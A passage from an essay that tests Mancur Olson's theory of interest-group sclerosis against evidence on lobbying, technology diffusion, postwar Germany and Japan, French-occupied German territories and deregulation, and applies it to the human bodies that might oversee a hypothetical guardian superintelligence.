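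An Olsonian could answer that the registers miss much of what Olson had in mind. A cartel can fix prices, and a licensing board can restrict entry for decades, without hiring a lobbyist. That is a fair reply for the century before 1960, but it does not explain the sudden rise afterwards. The safest reading is that time gives groups the opportunity to organise, and that much of their reason to do so comes from how much government decides. If so, the number of groups around a guardian's overseers would depend heavily on how much those overseers had to decide, and less on how long they had been in place.

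### Numbers and entrenchment

Even a perfect count of groups would not measure their power. Berkhout (2020), in *Group Populations*, an encyclopedia article on how scholars count interest groups, repeats two colleagues' remark that "politics is not basketball and numbers are not results". He also explains that the count depends on the definition. A lobbying register includes individual companies but omits associations that never contact officials, while a directory of associations does the reverse. Groups can also become more active without becoming more numerous. According to research on all the American states summarised by PoliSciData, a political science website, registrations held steady from the late 1980s while the number of lobbyists per organisation rose. The steady registrations are hard to reconcile with the growth between 1997 and 2007, but a rise in lobbyists per organisation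 would matter whether or not registrations also grew.

The density theory treats all groups as equal competitors. The political scientist Darren Halpin has criticised population ecology, the broader approach behind it, for assuming that groups are alike and hardly change, and Nownes and Bell apply his criticism to the density theory. They tested a version without the assumption of equal competitors, called Red Queen competition, which other researchers had already tried on non-political organisations. In this version, groups that have recently survived hard competition have learned from it, so they are harder for a newcomer to beat. Using data on the founding of American gay rights groups, Nownes and Bell found strong support for the idea that experienced incumbents discourage new entrants. A steady number of groups may therefore mean that the established ones have become too strong to challenge.

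The Red Queen theory also gives a reason to expect less entrenchment after a long quiet period. Organisations forget old lessons, and one that has faced no serious rival for decades should be a weak competitor. That weakness would help a newcomer who only had to outperform the incumbents, but it would help little against an incumbent with a legal monopoly, such as a licensing body, which does not need to compete well.

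Close and lasting contact with officials also seems to protect established groups. Boehmke found that fewer groups left the register in states with professional legislatures, which have longer sessions, better pay and more staff. The seven-year exit rate was about five percentage points lower in states well above average in professionalism than in states well below it. He suggests that groups can build longer relationships with legislators in the more professional states. A permanent, expert body overseeing a guardian would resemble a professional legislature more than a part-time one.

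A privilege may also outlive the group that won it. If the taxi drivers' association folds, the limit on licences stays in force, and anyone who has since paid a high price for a licence will want to keep the limit. The model can describe privileges as well as groups, with *f* as the number granted each year and *d* as the chance that somebody repeals one. If groups came and went at 11 per cent a year while councils and legislatures repealed almost nothing, the stock of privileges would keep growing long after the number of groups had levelled off.

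## Whether accumulated coalitions slow adaptation

The third premise is that accumulated coalitions slow adaptation. This would be false if lobbies only argued over who got what and left new machines and new firms alone. Olson divided the premise among three of his implications, which concern efficiency, the speed of group decisions and the adoption of new technology. Each involves a different mechanism, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

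### Efficiency, slow decisions and delayed change

Under Implication 4, narrow groups reduce efficiency and income because each accepts any privilege that brings it more than its own small share of society's loss. Politics also becomes more divisive, because people who compete over shares can gain only at one another's expense. But the accumulated losses can make a country poorer without permanently slowing its growth. Suppose an economy that would otherwise grow at 2 per cent a year acquires enough tariffs and licences over ten years to cost it 5 per cent of its income. It grows at about 1.5 per cent a year for that decade. If the privileges then stop multiplying, growth returns to 2 per cent, and the country stays 5 per cent poorer than it would have been.

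Implication 6 is that coalitions decide more slowly than the people and firms that belong to them. A taxi driver who wants to take bookings through a phone app can decide quickly on his own. His association has to consult its members, some of whom have just paid for radios, and then reach an agreement with the council. Coalitions also tend to fix prices rather than quantities. *The Rise and Decline and Rise Again of Mancur Olson*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, explains that members can easily see what a rival charges but may struggle to find out how much he sells.

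Olson added that coalitions have crowded agendas, and crowding can lengthen delays sharply. Suppose a committee can settle fifty questions a year. In the simplest queueing model, where questions arrive at random, the average time to a decision in years is one divided by the committee's spare capacity in questions per year. A decision therefore takes about five weeks on average if forty questions arrive each year, and a full year if forty-nine do. A crowded bargaining table also makes change harder. If a change needs the consent of ten bodies, and each independently agrees nine times out of ten, it goes through about 35 per cent of the time, falling to 12 per cent with twenty bodies.

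Slow decisions do not always come from selfish groups. The Marginal Revolution post quotes the journalist Ezra Klein on San Francisco's parklets, which are small seating areas in parking spaces. People worried about fire safety and disability access, and the city's transport agency was losing revenue. A campaigner for wheelchair access is hardly a distributional coalition, but her concerns lengthen the agenda as much as a cartel's would. In the many such processes Klein had seen, the people involved could usually give sensible reasons for what they did, even when nobody liked the outcome. He thought officials were so afraid of blame that they avoided small risks and ran very large ones by leaving big problems unsolved.

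Implication 7, on adopting new technologies and moving resources to new uses, is closest to the premise. Some of the delay comes from slow bargaining, as when the taxi association spends two years agreeing terms for the app. Some is deliberate, since drivers who paid a high price for a licence would lose money if the app let anybody carry passengers. The limit on licences also blocks reallocation, because when a new suburb needs more taxis, people who would drive them cannot get licences.

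Even deliberate delay need not lower a country's growth rate permanently. A country that adopts every new technology exactly ten years after the leaders grows as fast as they do. If the leaders grow at 2 per cent a year, it stays about 18 per cent poorer than they are. Its growth slows only while the delay is getting longer, so a comparison of growth rates can miss sclerosis once the delay has stopped increasing.

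### How an old industry buys a delay

Economists have several models of how vested interests block technology. In the deliberately simple model in *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2006), a producer of old equipment pays legislators to hold back a rival.

The model has three periods. In the first, the old producer has the market to itself. In the second, a rival arrives with equipment that yields *d* times as much output, where *d* is greater than 1. In the third, the rival learns to make its equipment more cheaply. The firms that buy the equipment choose whichever kind earns them more, so they pick the new kind when

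*d*(*p*ₒ/*p*ₙ)ᵅ > 1.

Here *p*ₒ is the price of the old equipment, *p*ₙ is the price of the new, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how output rises with the amount of equipment.

Before the rival arrives, the legislature can pass a regulation that adds τ to the rival's cost per unit. Suppose both kinds of equipment otherwise cost *c* to make. The lowest price each can charge is then *c* for the old producer and *c* + τ for the rival. So if *d*(*c*/(*c* + τ))ᵅ is at least 1, the new technology wins at once, whatever the legislature does.

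If the new technology is only modestly better, the regulation keeps the old one in use for another period. Legislators want something in return. Holding office is worth *b* to them in each period. Passing the regulation costs them *S* immediately, perhaps because a court might punish them, and it multiplies the value of their two remaining periods in office by β, which is below 1 if voters might throw them out. They accept a contribution *C* only if

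*C* ≥ 2*b*(1 − β) + *S*.

The old producer will pay at most what it would earn in the extra period. The table below uses illustrative numbers to calculate this amount for a regulation that doubles the rival's cost. It sets α at one half, the profit of an unchallenged monopolist at 100, *b* at 100 and *S* at 10. The regulation costs 10 under an autocrat, whose β is 1, and 70 in the democracy, where β is 0.7.

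| Advantage of the new technology | Profit from delaying it | Autocracy | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 99 | Delayed | Delayed |
| 20 per cent | 81 | Delayed | Delayed |
| 30 per cent | 52 | Delayed | Adopted |
| 40 per cent | 8 | Adopted | Adopted |

Small improvements are the easiest to block. An old producer facing a rival that is 5 per cent better can charge nearly the full monopoly price and still keep its customers, so it has plenty to spend on lobbying legislators. If the rival is much better, the old producer has to cut its price almost to cost, which leaves little for lobbying. An old industry with many competing producers could not afford to lobby either, because competition would have removed the profit. This fits Olson's view that small groups do most of the harm. The rival could in principle pay the old producer to step aside, and society would gain, but Comin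 and Hobijn thought such a deal would be hard to enforce.

In the model, lobbying delays growth but never ends it. By the third period, the rival's costs have fallen so far that buyers choose its equipment despite the regulation. Comin and Hobijn assume this because they think political barriers do not stop new technologies forever. The assumption is reasonable for one country among many, since firms elsewhere can improve the technology in the meantime. It would be harder to defend for a regulation that covered the whole world.

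### Looking for lobbies in the history of technology

Nobody has good records of lobbying over two centuries, so Comin and Hobijn tested the model indirectly. If the model is right, technologies with a close predecessor should spread slowly where legislators are easy to influence, while technologies without one should spread as fast there as anywhere else. They used data on 20 technologies in 23 of the leading industrial economies between 1788 and 2001, and judged from historical studies which technologies had a close predecessor. They counted the telegraph as a close predecessor of the telephone, because the telephone cut the time for typical tasks by a factor of less than three. They decided that Bessemer steel had no close predecessor, because the older crucible method took two weeks to make 50 pounds of steel and the Bessemer process made five tons in half an hour.

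Comin and Hobijn's regressions controlled for each technology's usual path of adoption and for each country's income, schooling and electricity production. Technologies with a close predecessor lagged more than the others in countries with military regimes, less democracy, weak courts, or legislatures that faced fewer constraints. They estimated that lobbies accounted for about half the variation in how far such technologies had spread. *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion* (2009), the published version, also concluded that lobbies are an important barrier to adoption and to development.

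Their historical cases illustrate the behaviour they had in mind. In the 1930s, Japan's government could limit output in industries it listed as "major", and established producers with older equipment often got their industry onto the list. In cotton spinning, the limits came to restrict newly installed spindles more than old ones. In cement, a cartel made its members leave much of their capacity idle. Some companies with more modern machinery left so they could expand, but the cartel appealed to the government, which forced them to accept the cartel's limits in 1934.

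The Chinese case is more dramatic but less conclusive. In the late nineteenth century, junk owners and officials who profited from shipping rice on the canals opposed railways. They got building permits refused, and some bridges were blown up. By 1899 China had 829 kilometres of track. Spain, about a nineteenth of its size, had 13 times as much, and Comin and Hobijn argue that Spain had no river transport to protect. But China was also poorer than Spain and had reason to fear foreign control of its railways, so opposition from shipping interests may not explain all of the delay.

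The statistical result has a similar weakness, since much of it depends on differences between countries. When Comin and Hobijn controlled for every fixed difference in how each country treated the two groups of technologies, the estimated effects of democracy and military rule fell by about half and were no longer statistically significant. The effect of a freer legislature remained significant, as did the effect of military rule under a stricter classification that also required the old industry to be concentrated. The estimate of one half also depends on attributing the whole differential effect of institutions to lobbying, which nobody observed directly.

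This is good evidence for Olson's claim that incumbents can delay technology, but much weaker evidence for his claim that stability makes the delay worse. Comin and Hobijn did not test the effect of how long each country had been at peace. The countries that held technologies back most were military regimes and weak democracies, whereas Olson would have expected the worst delays in old, settled democracies like Britain.

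### What the growth comparisons found

In his own statistical work, Olson compared American states. He counted a state's age from statehood, or from the end of the Civil War for former Confederate states, because he thought Reconstruction had rebuilt their institutions. He found a link between age and union membership, and also that incomes grew more slowly in older states and in states with more union members. Many later researchers followed his design.

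These correlations fit the theory, but another explanation fits them nearly as well. The southern states were poor in the middle of the twentieth century, which left them room for catch-up growth, and several of them passed laws that weakened unions. That alone could explain their fast growth and low union membership. They also look young in the data because Olson reset their age to 1865. Counted from statehood, Georgia and Virginia would be among the oldest, since both were among the original thirteen states.

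Union membership is also a strange measure of the groups Olson feared most. It leaves out a licensing board with nine members and a cartel of ten firms, but gives heavy weight to a national union with a million members, although by Olson's reasoning an organisation that broad has some interest in prosperity.

Some later researchers tested how interest groups affected efficiency or growth. Others, as Heckelman notes, related a country's stability directly to its growth without measuring the groups. These tests use how long a country has been stable as a proxy for its coalitions, but it could equally be a proxy for an old industrial base, an ageing population, or wealth.

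With that limitation, the evidence is fairly favourable to the theory. Heckelman reviewed more than 50 works and judged that it was "generally but certainly not universally supported". Regressions and narrative case studies supported it about equally. He found no sign that results differed between economics and political science journals, or by which side of the Atlantic a study's author worked on, so one discipline's habits are unlikely to explain the support. But the studies that copied Olson's design also copied its weaknesses, so the review does not amount to 50 independent confirmations.

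At least one study has tested the catch-up objection directly. Poorer countries can grow fast by borrowing technology from richer ones, and Germany and Japan were well behind the United States after the war. Lane and Ersson examined growth in the OECD countries from 1960 to 1983 and first allowed for each country's income in 1957. Starting income explained a good deal of the variation in growth, but less than half. They then added an index, by the economist Choi, of how long a country's political institutions had lasted without a major disruption. The index explained some of the remaining variation, and it seemed to matter more than starting income. This held after they allowed for the size of each country's service sector.

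Union membership and union centralisation, by contrast, added little explanatory power once Lane and Ersson had allowed for starting income. Either unions, the only groups they measured, are a poor proxy for distributional coalitions, or the age of institutions predicted slower growth for some other reason. Their data cannot show which. They also found that growth varied far more from year to year within countries than between them, and that a country's average growth in the 1960s was only moderately correlated (0.52) with its average from 1971 to 1983. Coalitions change slowly, so they can explain at most the steadier part of these differences.

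### Counting members instead of years

Another way to test the premise is to survey people about the groups they belong to. Knack's *Groups, Growth and Trust* (2003) compared countries by their citizens' membership of associations. It found little support for Olson's view that groups harm the economy, and only mixed support for Putnam's view that they help it. An earlier article by Knack and Philip Keefer, *Does social capital have an economic payoff?* (1997), found no link between membership of formal groups and economic performance in 29 market economies.

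Other results are stronger evidence against Olson. In *Social Capital and Regional Economic Growth*, Beugelsdijk and van Schaik (2003) found that among 54 European regions between 1950 and 1998, those with more active associations grew faster. If associations were mostly distributional coalitions, those regions should have grown more slowly.

Two features of these tests weaken them as evidence against the claim that accumulated coalitions slow adaptation. Membership surveys count people, so a choir of eighty counts for more than a group of ten steel producers, even though the producers can do more economic harm. A null result may also conceal two effects that cancel out. Knack (2002), in *Social capital, growth and poverty*, gives the example of a village whose social ties raise the return on a public project. If the same ties help the village win outside funds for the project, and those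 funds would have done more good in a poorer village, its cooperation can leave the country worse off. Knack expected the balance to depend on a country's institutions, because groups have less to gain by fighting over other people's income where property rights and the rule of law are secure.

Later researchers have tried to distinguish between kinds of association. Degli Antoni and Grimalda, in *Groups and trust*, report a field experiment with members of "Olson-type" groups, such as unions, parties and professional bodies, and members of "Putnam-type" groups, which are supposed to teach cooperation. In the 2014 version, members of Olson-type groups were more trustworthy than non-members but no more trusting. This is evidence against the view that lobby members are unusually selfish, but Olson's argument doesn't depend on that view. Bjørnskov (2022), in *Social trust and patterns of growth*,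 writes that later work has debunked Putnam's idea that voluntary associations create social trust.

### Growth after 1980

Olson published his theory when Germany and Japan still looked like the great successes of the post-war world. Japan's boom ended around 1990, and decades of slow growth followed. From the mid-1990s productivity growth sped up in the United States and slowed in much of Western Europe. Britain and the United States, which had gone longest without an upheaval, often grew faster than Germany and Japan, where Olson's theory held that the war had destroyed the old coalitions.

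Olson's theory predicts part of this. New coalitions should have formed in Germany and Japan after 1945 and eroded the two countries' advantage. In the simple model of formation and dissolution, a country that started with no groups in 1945 and lost 1 per cent of its groups a year would have about 79 by 1995. A country at peace since the late seventeenth century would have gone from about 185 to about 191 over the same period. The gap shrinks from about 185 groups to about 112. If growth depends on the number of groups, the theory explains why Germany and Japan slowed down but not why they fell behind.

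Coalitions might make a country poorer without permanently slowing its growth. Suppose each additional coalition lowers a country's income once. A country that loses its coalitions then grows quickly as it recovers the lost income, and later grows more slowly than its neighbours while new coalitions form. Once a country has nearly all the coalitions it will ever have, it grows at the normal rate. This version fits both the German boom and the later reversal, but it is an inference, not Olson's stated theory. It also makes the sclerosis of old societies less alarming, since they would stay somewhat poorer than they could be but would not keep falling further behind.

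In *The varieties of Eurosclerosis*, Olson (1996) responded to the record since 1982 by arguing that the same forces operate everywhere but take very different forms in countries with different initial conditions. This is plausible, since a Swedish union confederation and a Japanese cement cartel would not slow an economy in the same way, but it also makes the theory harder to refute. Lane and Ersson had already reported the complaint that the theory's defenders could always rescue it with an extra hypothesis, and "different initial conditions" can serve as one whenever a country doesn't fit.

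He had a better answer on catch-up. He argued that if poverty alone made countries grow fast, incomes across the world would have converged, and they had not. A few poor countries had led the world in growth, but poor countries as a whole had failed to gain on the rich. So a low starting point gives a country room to grow, but something else must determine whether it does. But catch-up was strong among the rich countries, which are the ones in dispute. Crafts, in *Making Europe Great Again*, lists several unavoidable reasons for Europe's slowdown after the early 1970s, including a narrower technology gap with the United States and fewer farm workers left to move into industry. Post-war reconstruction was also complete, and none of these causes involves a coalition.

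### From growth to oversight

An oversight apparatus has no growth rate by which to judge how well it adapts. Its people would have to notice and respond when the guardian misread an instruction, a new danger fell outside every office's remit, or an auditing method stopped working. One foolish refusal hardly affects economic growth, which results from millions of decisions, but one refusal in overseeing a guardian might matter more than everything else the apparatus did that century. A steady ten-year lag, which growth figures don't show, would also be a serious failing in a body whose job was to correct errors.

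So the growth regressions carry over poorly to a society under a guardian superintelligence, whichever side they favour. Implication 6 carries over better because it concerns procedures rather than markets. Auditors, councils and contractors would still have full agendas and need to collect consents, which would slow their decisions as it slows a taxi association's.

The model of blocked technology also applies to methods of examining the guardian, but the problem would be worse there. Firms can usually tell when a machine is 40 per cent better, because they make more money with it. Overseers might struggle to tell whether a new method was better than the licensed one, because the errors it was meant to catch would be rare and perhaps well hidden. The contractors who sold the licensed method could then block large improvements as well as small ones.

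Slowness would have some value here, however, because a council that gives a guardian a bad instruction might not get the chance to take it back, whereas a firm that adopts a bad machine loses only money. If most proposed changes were dangerous, a council that rejected nearly all of them would do better than one that adapted quickly. Requiring twenty parties to consent to any change would protect well against reckless new instructions, but it would also make it hard to withdraw an existing instruction that turned out to be a mistake.

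## What clears coalitions away, and whether it takes a war

Between 1950 and 1960, West Germany's output grew by almost 8 per cent a year and Britain's by less than 3 per cent. Olson thought much of the difference arose because dictatorship, defeat and occupation had destroyed Germany's distributional coalitions, while Britain's had survived. This comparison is the best-known support for the fourth premise, that upheaval clears coalitions away and little else does.

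### Germany and Japan after 1945

According to Henderson's Econlib biography of Olson, he expected a country to grow relatively fast if a totalitarian government or a foreign occupier had abolished or weakened its coalitions and a free, stable legal order had followed. Germany and Japan seemed to meet both conditions. Hitler's government dissolved the independent trade unions in 1933, and Japan's government did the same in 1940. In Germany, the occupiers later banned cartels, broke up the big Berlin banks and divided IG Farben, which had dominated the chemical industry. In Japan, they dissolved the holding companies of the *zaibatsu*, family-controlled groups such as Mitsui and Mitsubishi, and a land reform took most rented farmland away from landlords. On Olson's account, the surviving interests had neither the time nor the connections to win new monopolies from the government before growth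 took off.

Productivity growth in these two countries and the two undefeated powers followed the order Olson would expect. According to OECD data in *Productivity Growth in West Germany and the U.K.*, labour productivity in business rose by 8.6 per cent a year in Japan between 1960 and 1973, 4.5 per cent in West Germany, 3.6 per cent in Britain and 2.2 per cent in the United States. But France (5.4 per cent) and Belgium (5.3 per cent) both outpaced West Germany, though their interest groups had been cleared away much less thoroughly. Olson explained France's growth by pointing out that communist, socialist and Catholic unions competed for the same workers, often in the same workplace, so none of them could monopolise the supply of labour. If he is right, France grew because its groups were divided rather than because they had been removed.

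### What survived the occupation

Many of the German coalitions came back within a few years, and some never left, which weakens Germany as an example. Paqué (1994), in *The Causes of Post-War Slumps and Miracles*, argued that all the major interest groups quickly regained their traditional strength. They were also not much more encompassing than before, so Olson could not rescue the theory by saying that broader groups had replaced narrow ones. In a 1996 chapter, *Why the 1950s and not the 1920s?*, Paqué called the idea of a sharp break between the interest groups of the Weimar Republic and those of West Germany "untenable".

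*Understanding West German Economic Growth in the 1950s* (Eichengreen and Ritschl, 2008) describes how this happened. The occupation authorities wanted recognised spokesmen for labour, so they revived the Weimar unions, sometimes with the same leaders. The British relied on revived business associations to plan production in their zone. The regional banks that replaced Deutsche Bank ran a joint shadow board, which approved large loans and shared out revenues. They merged again after West Germany regained its sovereignty in 1955. Heavy industry also re-concentrated. The lasting exception was IG Farben, whose four successor companies kept their separate places in the market until the 1990s.

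The law changed slowly too. German courts had enforced cartel agreements since 1897, and resistance from heavy industry delayed a law against them until 1957. That law made most cartels illegal but exempted the sectors that governments had regulated after the Great Depression. Restrictions on who could open a pharmacy and the midwives' monopoly on attending births also survived. Even Ludwig Erhard, the minister whom Germans remember for freeing the economy in 1948, had spent part of the war planning economic reform with money from the top industry association.

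Historians disagree about where the surviving rules came from. Eichengreen and Ritschl emphasise the early years of Nazi rule, while the economic historian Mark Spoerer argues that early West Germany owed much more to Weimar traditions. Tolliday, who studied Volkswagen, rejects the idea of institutional "cleansing" and considers the legacies of both fascism and the British occupation vital to the company's success. The dispute hardly matters for Olson's purposes, because on any of these accounts much of the earlier institutional order survived.

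This weakens the case that war cures sclerosis, but groups that could outlast a dictatorship, a total defeat and a foreign occupation must be even harder to remove than Olson supposed.

### Recovery from a collapse

West Germany could also have grown quickly even if its coalitions had survived. From mid-1944, Allied bombers concentrated on power supplies, synthetic fuel and railways. Most factories survived but could not get coal, and output in what became West Germany fell by about two thirds within a year. Yet industrial capacity in 1948 was 13 per cent higher than in 1936. An economy in this state can grow very fast just by getting its mines, railways and factories working together again. In 1950, output per head was still 30 to 40 per cent below its 1941 level, leaving much of the recovery still to come.

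Eichengreen and Ritschl tested this explanation against two others, investment and the movement of workers from farms to more productive jobs. If the boom had come mainly from investment, as in the standard model of catch-up growth, capital per worker should have grown three times as fast as output per worker. It grew more slowly, at 4.6 per cent a year against 6.9 for output. The share of workers outside agriculture rose from 78 to 87 per cent over the decade, which could have added at most about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth, even if the departing farm workers had been producing nothing.

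They then predicted growth in the 1950s for 15 Western European countries from each country's starting income, farm employment and fall in output. When they measured the fall from 1938 to 1948, West Germany grew about 1.1 percentage points a year faster than predicted. Measuring it from 1941 to 1946, which captures the collapse better, reduced the gap to 0.6 points, and a more exact measure of growth reduced it to less than 0.3. That leaves little growth to attribute to the loss of coalitions. However, the countries whose output fell furthest also tended to go through the most upheaval, and the effects of the two are hard to separate with only 15 countries. The survival of the German groups is stronger evidence against Olson than this regression.

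Germany's first defeat is also a problem for Olson's explanation. The country lost a war and had a revolution in 1918, but it grew slowly and had persistent unemployment in the 1920s. Olson's explanation requires the upheaval of 1918 to have left the coalitions strong and that of 1945 to have left them weak. Paqué proposed instead that the same rigid institutions existed after both upheavals and magnified the effects of both good and bad economic shocks. If negotiated wages adjust slowly, for example, firms cut many jobs after a bad shock, but a jump in productivity lets them hire many more people before wages catch up.

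Booth, Melling and Dartmann raised a more general objection in *Institutions and Economic Growth* (*Journal of Economic History*, 1997). They compared West Germany, Sweden and Britain between 1945 and 1955, and argued that changing markets and politics helped determine which institutions emerged. So institutions were partly a result of events that Olson used them to explain. Olson replied in the same journal with *An Appreciation* (1997). The objection does not refute him, because an institution can be both a result of earlier events and a cause of later ones, but it makes the German boom harder to use as evidence. In 1950, during an energy crisis, the German miners' union won pay rises of 9 and 10 per cent. Wage restraint began to have an effect only in the mid-1950s, when the recovery was already well established, so growth may have made the unions cooperative rather than the reverse.

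### German territories under French rule

An earlier occupation allows a more careful test. From 1792, French armies conquered parts of Germany, where they abolished the guilds and the remaining feudal obligations and introduced a civil code that made everyone equal before the law. The guilds in particular were distributional coalitions in Olson's sense. They controlled entry to almost every major occupation, and in Cologne and Aachen they delayed the arrival of new spinning and weaving machines.

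Acemoglu, Cantoni and colleagues (2011), in *The Consequences of Radical Reform*, compared 19 German territories, eight of which had spent between 3 and 19 years under French rule. They argued that the comparison was close to an experiment, because the French wanted buffer states and converts to the Revolution and did not choose places for their growth prospects. There are no good income figures, so they used urbanisation, the share of people living in towns of more than 5,000. Their main comparison left out the territories east of the Elbe, where landlords had much more power over peasants.

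| Year | Urbanisation under French rule (per cent) | Urbanisation elsewhere west of the Elbe (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 8.1 | 7.7 |
| 1800 | 11.8 | 8.5 |
| 1850 | 15.0 | 12.4 |
| 1875 | 28.7 | 22.2 |
| 1900 | 43.6 | 35.6 |

The occupied territories had made no visible gains by 1850, but then they pulled ahead. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that the reforms helped only once industrial technology reached Germany and new firms could use it.

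Some unoccupied territories also reformed, partly out of fear of France. To isolate the changes that France imposed, Acemoglu and colleagues calculated the average number of years that four reforms had been in force in each territory. They used the territory's years of French rule to predict this average, then tested whether territories with higher predicted averages urbanised faster. Each extra year went with about 0.29 percentage points more urbanisation. By 1900 the reforms had been in force about 18 years longer on average in the occupied territories than in the others west of the Elbe, which would account for about 5 percentage points of the 8-point gap in the table. But Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledged that the benefits were statistically significant only in some versions of the analysis. They were more confident that the reforms had done no harm.

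Critics doubt even the benefits of French rule. Kopsidis and Bromley (2016, *The French revolution and German industrialization*) argue that Acemoglu and colleagues misdated the reforms and that the result disappears when the dates are corrected. They also think three to six years of French rule was too short to matter decades later, and that coal and earlier industry explain which regions industrialised first, though Acemoglu and colleagues had found much the same result when they left out the coal-rich Ruhr. Edwards (2021, *Can Institutional Transplants Work?*) used more detailed data on Prussian counties and found no favourable effect of French rule after allowing for regional differences that existed before the invasion.

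Edwards also gives a reason to distrust urbanisation as a measure. Around 1800, about a quarter of the population lived in towns in both western and eastern Prussia, but manufacturing employed 9.7 per cent of people in the west and 3.6 per cent in the east, because much western industry was rural. Territories with similar urbanisation in 1750 could therefore have had quite different economies. The main comparison partly avoids this by leaving out the east, but the same problem could arise on a smaller scale within the west. The effect on growth is best treated as unproven.

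The fate of the guilds is clearer. The French abolished them in the Rhineland in 1795, and they did not return. Prussia took over most of the region in 1815, and the businessmen and officials who had risen under French rule fought successfully to keep the French legal codes. The old dynasties returned to Hanover, Brunswick and Hesse-Kassel and restored the guilds, which lasted until the 1860s. Conquest removed the guilds in all these places, but they stayed away only where both the next government and people who had gained from the change wanted them gone.

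A dangerous neighbour can sometimes prompt the reforms that an occupier would impose. Prussia reformed without becoming a French satellite. Its officials had debated serfdom and the guilds since the late eighteenth century, but they acted only after Napoleon's army crushed Prussia's in 1806. The government formally abolished serfdom in 1807 and ended the guilds' restrictions in 1810. Also in 1810, Baden, which France never ruled, adopted a version of the French civil code.

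### Why war is the wrong variable

War can make interest groups stronger, especially on the winning side. A government at war needs steel, food and soldiers quickly, and dealing with a few associations is easier than dealing with thousands of firms. British officials used cartels to help supply the military during the Second World War, and collusive agreements covered about 60 per cent of British manufacturing in the 1930s and the war years. Germany also gave business associations a large part in running its war economy from 1941.

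In *Patriotic Partnerships* (2002), the sociologist Theda Skocpol, with Ziad Munson, Andrew Karch and Bayliss Camp, found that Americans founded many of their largest voluntary associations in the decades after the Civil War, and that the First World War brought another surge in membership. Groups that helped the war effort, such as the Red Cross, gained members and official approval. But the National German-American Alliance disbanded in 1918 under pressure from Congress, so even a victorious war can destroy a group that seems to be on the wrong side.

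Most of these associations were broad, and many had little interest in taking income from anyone. But the same process helped create one of the most effective American lobbies. County farm bureaus began as local partners of government farm advisers. The federal government paid for many more advisers during the First World War to raise food production, and in 1919 the bureaus formed a national federation. Olson later used the Illinois Farm Bureau to explain selective incentives, because it lobbied for subsidies and also offered farmers cheap car insurance.

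Heckelman notes that Olson's theory implies constant instability also creates new opportunities for rent-seeking. Every new regime has offices, licences and confiscated property to hand out, and people have little reason to build a factory when they expect another coup soon and could compete for a licence instead. The theory therefore implies that one upheaval followed by a long peace is better than repeated upheaval.

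War matters in Olson's theory only when it destroys interest groups, or their channels of influence, and something then stops them from returning. Losing a war had this effect on the Rhineland guilds but not on Deutsche Bank. A peaceful reform could in principle have the same effect.

### Clearing without violence

Olson's favourite remedy was free trade, which can undermine a cartel without anyone having to defeat it in parliament. A union that relies on the cartel's profits loses bargaining power too. Olson's most striking example was Japan after the Meiji restoration of 1868, when treaties with Western governments prevented it from charging tariffs above 5 per cent. The Japanese found the treaties humiliating, and Olson remarked that they were "humiliated all the way to the bank". But foreign powers had forced the treaties on Japan, so the remedy was peaceful only in a limited sense.

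Western Europe is a better example of countries opening themselves willingly. Germany kept its tight rules on banking, insurance, transport and energy until the 1990s, when European legislation removed many of them despite bitter German resistance. The pressure came from a larger jurisdiction that German lobbies did not control. Other groups adapted. The German farm lobby stayed powerful, and as European institutions took over farm policy, they managed markets with much the same instruments as Germany had. A wider market gives an interest group more competitors and a more distant government to lobby, but the group can eventually gain influence there too.

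American airlines faced no foreign competition on domestic routes. From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board, a federal agency, decided which routes airlines could fly and what they could charge, and in forty years it admitted no new major carrier. But it had no power over flights within a single state, and airlines that flew only inside California or Texas often charged about half as much as regulated airlines did for journeys of similar length. Senate hearings publicised the difference in 1975, when inflation had made voters angry about prices. President Carter then appointed the economist Alfred Kahn to run the board, and Kahn loosened its rules before Congress voted to deregulate the industry in 1978. Most large airlines and their unions had opposed deregulation.

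The Civil Aeronautics Board closed at the start of 1985, and nobody has rebuilt it. Deregulation removed one channel of influence, but the groups the board had protected survived and later found narrower ones. The airlines' association and the pilots' union both continued, and by the mid-2010s mergers had left four airlines with about 80 per cent of the domestic market. Established airlines also hold many of the take-off and landing slots at crowded airports, and the law still bars foreign airlines from domestic routes.

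New Zealand went further. In 1984 it had some of the heaviest protection in the rich world, but the conditions that had made it affordable were gone. Britain, once its main customer, had joined the European Economic Community in 1973. A run on the currency during the 1984 election forced the incoming Labour government to devalue by 20 per cent. Over the next few years, the government removed most farm subsidies, phased out import licences and turned government departments into companies. It could act quickly because New Zealand had a single parliamentary chamber and an electoral system that usually gave one party full control. Removing many privileges at once probably also helped, since farmers who lost their subsidies could expect cheaper imports.

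New Zealand's farm subsidies have not returned in four decades, although the farmers' federation still exists. Other parts of the old order came back in new forms. In 2001 Parliament allowed the largest dairy cooperatives to merge into a company, Fonterra, that collected more than 90 per cent of the country's milk. Voters disliked the speed of the reforms, and in 1993 they chose proportional representation, which makes it harder for any one party to repeat them. The economy also grew slowly for years after 1984, so New Zealand is better evidence that a democracy can clear out coalitions than that it will prosper soon afterwards.

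Peaceful decrees do not always last, either. Japan's shogunate banned merchant guilds in 1841 and allowed them again ten years later. The American and New Zealand reforms lasted longer. In both countries, the reformers removed the agency or the budget that had supplied the privileges and left the organisations alone.

### Technology as a solvent

A new technology can remove a privilege without any reformer if it destroys the income that pays for the lobbying that protects it. In a 2026 essay for Econlib, Max Molden asks whether artificial intelligence could do this peacefully, using Germany's tax advisers as his example. German tax law is so complicated that many people pay an adviser, so advisers have a reason to oppose simplifying it. If an AI system could handle a tax return for a fraction of the price, the advisers would lose revenue and have less to spend on lobbying against simplification.

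Molden himself thinks this account is too optimistic. He expects the advisers to spend heavily while they still can, and to ask for a law, justified by privacy or liability, that makes an AI-prepared return invalid until a certified human has checked and stamped it. Such a law would protect them better than the regulation in Comin and Hobijn's model, which a much better technology could overcome, because returns would still need the human stamp however cheap or accurate the AI became. Molden proposes alerting the general public, but the public is the large, unorganised group that Olson thought least likely to act.

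People want simple taxes partly because complicated ones take time and money to deal with. If AI makes complicated taxes easy to deal with, fewer voters will care about the complexity, and legislators will have less trouble adding exemptions for favoured groups. Tax advisers might gradually disappear while the exemptions multiply.

The job of overseeing a guardian superintelligence would exist so that a human has to sign off. A better machine could replace tax advisers, but it could not by itself remove the need for human consent, so overseers would have a much better argument than tax advisers for keeping a human in the process. Technology could still replace some of the work around that consent, such as routine testing.

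### Which forces need an outside rival

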